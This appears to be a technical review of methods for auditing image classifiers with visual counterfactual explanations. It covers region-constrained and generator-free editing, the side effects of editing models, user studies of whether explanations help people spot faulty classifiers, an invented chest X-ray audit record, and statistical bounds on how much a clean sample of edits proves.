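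For the CelebA faces, the language model proposed 27 concepts, and six passed the 15 per cent filter. Like the parts in the worked example, some concepts had a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate scores. Glasses and a receding hairline had CaCE values of 11.5 and 2.0 per cent separately, but 24.6 per cent together.

The filter could make an auditor miss such a combination. In the red-metal test, "metal object" had a DI of 3.6 per cent, so the 15 per cent threshold would have removed it before anyone could combine it with "red object". An auditor who suspects that two concepts work together should test the pair even if one of them correlates only weakly with the decision.

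In the driving scenes, the classifier had a planted bias, because its training data linked vehicles in the left lane to "cannot turn right". GIFT found this bias but ranked "dense traffic" slightly higher. Adding dense traffic to a street will often put cars in the left lane, so part of the 51 per cent may come from the planted bias. Editing traffic only in the other lanes would help separate the effect of dense traffic from that of the planted bias.

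### Confining the edit to a chosen region

Instead of taking a finished edit apart, an explainer can make an edit that has only one part. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, fix a region R before the search begins and require

f(x′) = y′ and (1 − R) · x′ = (1 − R) · x

where R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The second condition keeps every outside pixel identical to the original, so the flip can only come from the new content inside R. ACE and CLEAR also use masks, but they derive them from the classifier or from an earlier edit. Here, R can come from a person, a segmentation model or a saliency map.

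RCSB fills the region with a generator trained to complete images with missing areas. At each step, it estimates the finished image, runs f on the estimate, and uses f's gradient to guide the next step. It does not need a second classifier or a penalty for distance from the original. To keep more of the original content, the search can start from a partly noised version of the region instead of pure noise.

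Sobieski and colleagues use a bird image to show what goes wrong when edits are not confined to one region. An earlier explainer changed a classifier's prediction from "jay" to "bulbul" by altering the head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and the copyright caption. A viewer who expects the head to matter will probably attribute the new prediction to the head, and the image contains no evidence against this. RCSB produced one edit confined to the head and another confined to the body, and each changed the classifier's prediction.

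They also warn about explainers built on general image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about 5 billion images, compared with roughly 1 million for an ImageNet classifier. Such a generator may add realistic features that were absent from the classifier's training data. If one of these features changes the decision, that reveals little about what the classifier learned.

On ImageNet, RCSB produced more realistic images than earlier explainers and changed the classifier's decision on more images in the hardest task. For edits between zebras and sorrel horses, its most realistic setting had an FID of 8.0 and a flip rate of 94.7 per cent, while DVCE had 33.1 and 57.8 per cent. The researchers reran DVCE but took most other rivals' results from earlier papers, and they acknowledge that leaving pixels unchanged may improve RCSB's FID.

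The choice of region had surprisingly little effect on the flip rate, given here in per cent:

| Region open to changes | Zebra / sorrel | Cheetah / cougar | Egyptian / Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important 10% of the image, by saliency map | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The animal, outlined by a segmentation model | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Random shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
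| 10% of the image, ignoring the 70% of pixels with the highest saliency | 79.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 |

Sobieski and colleagues present these results as evidence of RCSB's versatility, but the results also weaken the causal claim an audit can make. If RCSB can flip a classifier's decision by changing almost any tenth of the image, a flip caused by editing the bird's head is weak evidence that the classifier normally relies on the head. It shows that some new content in the head, with everything else unchanged, is enough to flip the decision. An auditor should therefore also run RCSB on random regions of the same size and measure how much more often edits to the chosen region flip the decision.

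RCSB also differs from the mouth-only test in the worked example, which showed that the mouth change already in the edit could not flip f. RCSB would search for a new mouth that could flip f, and might find one.

A successful edit can lead to overconfidence about what caused the decision to change. A red eye added to a bird's head might change the decision only in combination with features already present elsewhere in the image, and the edit's success does not rule out shortcuts that it left untouched. The method also can't show how changes in several objects work together if the region contains only one of them. Its quality drops when the region covers more than about 40 to 45 per cent of the image.

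### Transferring pixels from the classifier's own explanations

RCSB still depends on a generator to fill the region. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to explaining one black box with another, and their method uses no generator. It changes scans that a classifier labels healthy until the classifier labels them diseased.

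The method begins with scans that the classifier labels diseased. The tool ReX covers different combinations of regions in each scan and checks which combinations keep the "diseased" label. It repeats this with smaller regions to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the label when everything else is covered. A stricter version, the complete explanation, also requires that covering those pixels in the full scan changes the label.

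To edit a healthy-labelled scan, the algorithm then:

1. finds the most similar diseased-labelled scan by L2 distance
2. lists the distinct pixel values in that scan's explanation
3. places a small rectangle on the healthy-labelled scan, at the centre of where the explanation lay in the other scan
4. moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier
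5. takes larger steps, and then tries larger rectangles, until the label changes or the edit exceeds a distance limit.

A clinician can also choose where to edit the image, to test whether changing a particular structure is enough to change the label. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and the edit shows how small a change would have changed its label to "tumour".

Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin lesion images that the classifiers had labelled negative. Using complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67 per cent of the skin images within 0.48. It outperformed a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model at short distances. On skin images, both generators succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed. The adversarial network's edited images were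 also much more alike than the originals, which suggests it had learned one standard change and applied it to every image.

An auditor can trace every value in the raw edit to a particular scan and its explanation, but the causal evidence from that scan does not fully apply to the edit. ReX showed that certain pixels, in their original arrangement, were enough to produce the label in that scan. The algorithm keeps the pixels' values but discards their arrangement, then inserts the values into a scan of a different brain. The new flip shows that the patch changes the label there, but not that it does so for the same reason the pixels produced the label in the original scan.

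The edit could also be adversarial, since the search looks for a small change without testing whether that change is medically meaningful. Kelly and colleagues accept such edits in an audit, because a trivial change that produces a diagnosis of disease is a fault worth finding. An auditor can use the second-classifier test to check whether the fault is specific to one set of weights.

An optional step smooths the edges of the patch after the algorithm last runs the classifier f, so the auditor should run f again on the smoothed image. The method also needs a varied set of diseased scans, because it can use only values found in them. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

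### When the checking editor makes its own changes

GIFT uses one image model to check hypotheses that came from another. If the model doing the checking adds glasses to a young face and also ages the skin around the eyes, the aged skin might be what changes the decision to "old". GIFT's test assumes that an edit leaves other concepts "relatively undisturbed", as Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge. For many local edits, GIFT redraws only the area inside a mask, but a mask for glasses also contains eyelids and wrinkles, so the edit could still change them.

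They attribute the effect of glasses to a bias in the training data, where glasses and old age often occur together. An editor trained on similar photographs could have learned the same association. On CLEVR, adding or removing cubes had a CaCE of 11.1 per cent for a classifier trained to detect red metal objects, almost the same as the 11.5 per cent for glasses on faces. The editor has to give each new cube a colour and material, so it may sometimes have added a red metal cube. The two experiments used different images and editors, but an effect of this size needs a control.

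The auditor can repeat the test with a second editor that is built differently, or paste in glasses cut from another photograph. Similar results make it less likely that a quirk of one editor caused the effect. Repeating the test doubles the editing work, and two editors trained on similar photographs may have learned the same associations. If the results differ, the auditor still has to find out which one is wrong.

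As a control, the auditor can ask the same editor to redraw the same area without changing the concept, so that faces with glasses keep them and faces without glasses don't gain them. Suppose the real edit changes 32 of 200 decisions in the expected direction and the control changes 20. The real edit changed only 12 more decisions, or 6 per cent of the images, so most of its apparent effect could come from redrawing. The control requires another 200 edits. It also misses changes that appear only when the editor adds or removes glasses, such as extra wrinkles.

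Making a visible but supposedly irrelevant edit, such as changing the colour of a shirt, can reveal some of the editor's side effects, but it is hard to be sure the edit is irrelevant. If the new shirt colour changes the classifier's decision, the editor may also have altered the face, or the classifier may use shirt colour.

**Blind inspection.** Two people compare each original with its edited version and list every difference, without knowing which concept the editor was asked to change or what the classifier answered. Suppose they find altered skin in 60 of the 200 pairs, and the effect of glasses is 16 per cent over all the pairs but 5 per cent over the other 140. The altered skin then probably explains much of the effect. The auditor should set the rule for excluding pairs before looking at the classifier's output, and should report both figures because the excluded faces may differ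 from the rest in other ways.

At one minute per pair, two people need almost seven hours for each concept. They will also miss faint changes that f can detect, so each pair still needs a difference map.

Auditors can avoid image editing altogether. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) introduces FaithTrace, which measures, in the classifier's feature space, how strongly a concept described in words influences the prediction. Because FaithTrace doesn't edit the image, it can't introduce unintended changes such as an added wrinkle. But it relies on a vision-language model to connect the words to the classifier's features, so the auditor has to check that connection instead.

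For some concepts, the best control is a pair of real photographs. An auditor can photograph each person with and without glasses, in the same light, and run the classifier on both photographs. This works for glasses, hats and make-up, but not for age or a tumour.

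## What an audit lets people conclude from an image explanation

An audit can support three separate claims. The narrowest is that one edit correctly describes one decision, which an auditor can establish by undoing parts of the edit and rerunning the classifier f. A broader claim is that the explainer's edits are usually right for a certain kind of image. Supporting this claim requires a random sample of attempts, including failures, and preferably a planted shortcut that the explainer found. The broadest claim is that people can rely on f. An accurate explanation doesn't establish this, and it may be the best reason to reject f.

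Rodríguez and colleagues trained a biased classifier and an unbiased one, and edits towards a smile changed the person's gender more often for the biased one. The explainer worked correctly in both cases, so the right conclusion is to discard the biased classifier. A bad explanation, however, reveals little about the classifier, which may be sound.

People can have the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues mention in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) that participants in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment although they knew it was biased. An audit report should therefore state its verdict on the classifier explicitly.

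### Early experiments with birds

The first user studies of visual counterfactuals tested whether the explanations help people learn to tell bird species apart. Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student practised on nine images of two species, then classified five test images from memory. When a student answered wrongly in practice, one version of the screen showed only that the answer was wrong. A second version added a heat map from Grad-CAM, a saliency method, and a third highlighted the regions that the counterfactual method would swap between the two birds.

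Students scored 71.09 per cent without explanations, 74.29 per cent with Grad-CAM and 78.77 per cent with counterfactuals. The advantage of counterfactuals reached only 87 per cent confidence over no explanation and 51 per cent over Grad-CAM, both below the usual 95. A smaller test with nine people who knew no machine learning also found higher scores with counterfactuals (72.4 per cent) than without explanations (61.7 per cent).

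Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger version in 2022 with 25 paid online workers and 155 pairs of species. They replaced the species' names with "class A" and "class B", because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" reveals the answer. The workers studied ten pairs of photographs in which everything outside the highlighted regions was blurred, then classified ten test images.

| Method behind the explanations | Random images (%) | Selected images (%) |
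|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7 | 64.3 |
| SCOUT, based on saliency maps | 77.4 | 62.8 |

The researchers selected the images on which the new method did best at matching body parts, such as a wing with a wing. They did this to exaggerate the difference, so the random images give the fairer comparison. They report no significance test with these scores, and the study had no group that learned without explanations.

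Teaching scores also depend on the classifier. If a classifier identified one bird species by the water behind it, a faithful explanation would highlight the water, and students would learn little about the bird. The low score would come from the classifier, so an auditor can't use a teaching score to judge an explainer without knowing what the classifier relies on.

### Whether people notice a fault

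*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) repeats an estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Sixt and colleagues ran one of the few tests that match an auditor's task. They drew abstract animals made of eight blocks, in two classes that differ in leg position. They tied the animals' colour and block shape to the class, and trained a classifier on the images. Participants then judged which of five attributes were relevant to the classifier.

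The study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. One group saw counterfactuals, and a second saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output. A third group, which was given automatically discovered concepts, did worse than guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100.0 | 85.9 |
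| Colour (planted) | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Block shape (planted) | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The overall difference was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also led some to believe that the background mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edits changed the background by an average of 0.045 and the legs by 0.662. Even so, 21 participants noticed the background change, and 12 of them thought it meant the background was relevant.

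Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network as the classifier and made the edits by running it backwards, so this explainer had no separate generator. Passenger changes can therefore mislead people even without a second opaque model. An auditor who finds such a change should mark it on the image, since readers may notice it and draw their own conclusion. The strong result for sorted images is also a reason to include a grid of real photographs in every audit report, which takes almost no effort.

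A misleading explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied five images and then predicted a classifier's output for seven new ones. Some received a map of regions that generally catch the eye, which had nothing to do with the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who received no explanation.

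Medical studies of counterfactuals have mostly not tested whether experts can use them to spot a faulty classifier. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), pathologists listed the tissue features that changed between original and edited images, and tried to tell 150 real images from 150 generated ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* asked ophthalmologists and AI researchers to pick the generated image out of three. These tasks test whether experts can read the edits and whether the images look real. An expert could do well at both without noticing that the classifier is faulty.

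The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent of those it covers, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation among 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the saliency map was not significant.

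Results are less encouraging when the AI is wrong. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the finding together with a written report. Across all explanation types, half the participants trusted false diagnoses. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

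Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent in the most experienced group and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent in the least experienced.

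Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for such tests. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Adding accurate but mostly irrelevant details made participants more likely to rate the model as fair. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people with a better understanding of a biased model trusted it less. Neither study used edited images, but both suggest that a successful explanation of a bad classifier should lower people's trust in it.

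A better test would include explanations that researchers know are wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the explanations for insulin doses in ten cases and didn't tell the clinicians. For images, researchers could replace some edits with unguided controls, or with edits made for a different classifier, and count how many clinicians object. As of October 2026, no published study of visual counterfactuals in medicine seems to have done this.

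### Where people and classifiers disagree

An edit can also reveal a difference between what changes a classifier's answer and what would change a person's. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *V-CECE* by editing street scenes one object at a time until a classifier switched from "stop" to "move".

For each scene, the method finds the most similar scene in the other class and lists the objects in both. A matching algorithm then finds the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other with the smallest total change, measured by how far apart the objects' names are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Stable Diffusion makes the edits one by one, and the classifier labels the image after each. One version has a vision-language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) choose the order of the edits, another ranks them by how often they separate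 the two classes across the whole dataset, and a third combines the two.

In a survey, 31 people looked at these sequences, marked the step at which the answer should change, and judged whether the images had severe visual faults.

| Classifier | Edits before the classifier switched | Edits before people would switch | Images judged sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.71 |
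| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.24 |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.17 |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 79.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.01 |

In one scene, the first edit removed a car that was blocking the road. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then switched its answer to "move", as people would have. DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, switched only after six edits, which also removed the pavement and a building. The first edit is the most useful to an auditor because it removed the obvious reason to stop without changing DenseNet's answer. The sixth image is harder to interpret because it contains many other changes.

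Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models understand these scenes in a way compatible with people, and that the conventional classifiers do not. But the design exaggerates the gap. Each sequence ended when the classifier switched, so nobody could mark a later step than the classifier's, and the human average had to be lower. The size of the gap, which was 3.0 edits for DenseNet and 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped to order and place the edits, though, which may have given it an advantage as a classifier. The Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones.

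Faulty images are another possible cause. About 40 per cent of DenseNet's images had visible faults. (The paper's main text gives this figure as 59.7 per cent, but in its table and appendix that is roughly the share of images without faults.) If Stable Diffusion left a smudge where the car had been, DenseNet may have responded to the smudge. Photographs of the same street with and without a car would help to test this.

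### The audit record

A written record lets someone else check which claims the evidence supports. In the invented case below, a classifier is meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube to drain the trapped air, so the tube is an obvious shortcut for the classifier.

| Entry | What to record | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Weights, preprocessing, decision threshold | Version 2.3, 256 × 256 pixels, threshold 0.5 |
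| Explainer | Code, generator and its training data, masks, settings, seeds | Latent diffusion explainer, version 1.1; generator trained on the same hospital's X-rays; no mask |
| Images and target class | Population, sampling method, target | 400 X-rays from January to June 2026, drawn at random from those that f labelled "collapsed lung"; target "no collapsed lung" |
| Failures | Every attempt without a flip, with timeouts listed separately | 340 flips (85%), 36 attempts without a flip, 24 timeouts |
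| Pixel changes | Changed area, with and without guidance | Median of 9% of pixels; 5% in the unguided control |
| Attribute changes | Each kind of change, and who or what identified it | Two radiologists checked 100 random flips: lung edge changed in 71, tube faded in 62, ribs changed in 18 (16 in the controls) |
| Boundary tests | Share of flips that carry over to copies of f, and the copies' agreement with f on real images | All three copies accepted 272 flips (80% of flips, 68% of attempts) and agreed with f on 93% of comparable X-rays |
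| Interventions | Effect of undoing each change | Undoing the tube change restored "collapsed lung" in 48 of 62 edits, the lung edge in 39 of 71, the ribs in 0 of 18 |
| Real images | Any check that needs no editing | 40 patients with fully re-expanded lungs: f answered "collapsed lung" for 24 with the tube in place and for 3 after its removal |

The audit record should include the target class because an explanation can depend heavily on it. Goyal and colleagues explained the same bird photograph using different comparison photographs. The most important region was the same 78 per cent of the time when the comparison photographs showed one target species, but 42 per cent of the time when they showed different target species.

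The last part of the record lists the claims that follow, and in this case the verdict is mixed:

- **The single edits:** in 48 edits, the flip depended on the fading of the tube. The auditor can present these as explanations that involve the tube, with any changes to the ribs marked as passenger changes.
- **The explainer:** it is good enough to reveal reliance on the tube in X-rays like these. It gives no explanation for 15 per cent of them, and the 68 flips that the copies did not all accept need a separate review.
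- **The classifier:** it fails. A tube means that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung, and f raised a false alarm for 24 of the 40 recovered patients who still had one. Patients with an untreated collapse have no tube, so f may miss the very people the hospital wants to find.

The hospital should not use this classifier, and the explainer helped people reach that decision. The 39 edits in which the lung edge mattered don't change it, because they show only that the classifier also uses a sensible cue.

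### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 60 edits at random and finds no faulty ones, where a faulty edit is one whose most visible change has no effect on f. The true rate of faulty edits could still be about 5 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n edits is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

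p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, that gives 4.9 per cent. A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives 5 per cent.

| Edits checked, none faulty | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

In the X-ray case, only 18 edits changed the ribs, and undoing those changes never restored the original decision. With so few edits, the ribs could still matter in up to 15 per cent of similar ones.

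If the auditor finds one faulty edit among the 60, the upper bound rises to about 7.7 per cent.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the check catches only 80 per cent of them, the bound for 60 clean edits rises from 4.9 to 6.1 per cent. The formula also assumes independent cases, so 60 X-rays from ten patients provide weaker evidence than 60 from 60 patients. If the auditor drew the sample only from successful flips, the bound does not cover images that the explainer couldn't flip.

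### When an audit expires

The audit applies to one set of classifier weights. Sixt and colleagues point out that a feature's importance depends on the network's architecture, training process and random starting weights, so retraining on the same photographs can produce a classifier that relies on different features. Changing the decision threshold also matters, because an edit that flips the classifier's decision at 0.5 may not flip it at 0.8.

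As a quick first check, the auditor can run the new classifier on the images saved from the old audit, including those with one change undone. If many predictions differ from the old classifier's, the old explanations no longer apply. Matching predictions suggest that the findings about the old shortcuts still hold, but the new classifier may have learned others, so the auditor still has to run the explainer again.

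Replacing the generator can alter the flip rate, the passenger changes and the kinds of edit the explainer can make, so the auditor has to repeat every test that uses edited images. Results from real images remain valid as long as f is the same, so the finding about the 40 recovered patients would still hold.

Images from a different scanner, hospital or patient group can change both the classifier's behaviour and the generator's errors. Žigutytė and colleagues trained their cancer classifiers on tissue preserved in formalin and embedded in paraffin, then tested several of them on fresh-frozen tissue, which they describe as a shift in the type of data. An audit on the first kind of tissue would not cover the second. The auditor needs a new random sample from the new population, and cases from the earlier audit don't count toward the new 60-case bound.
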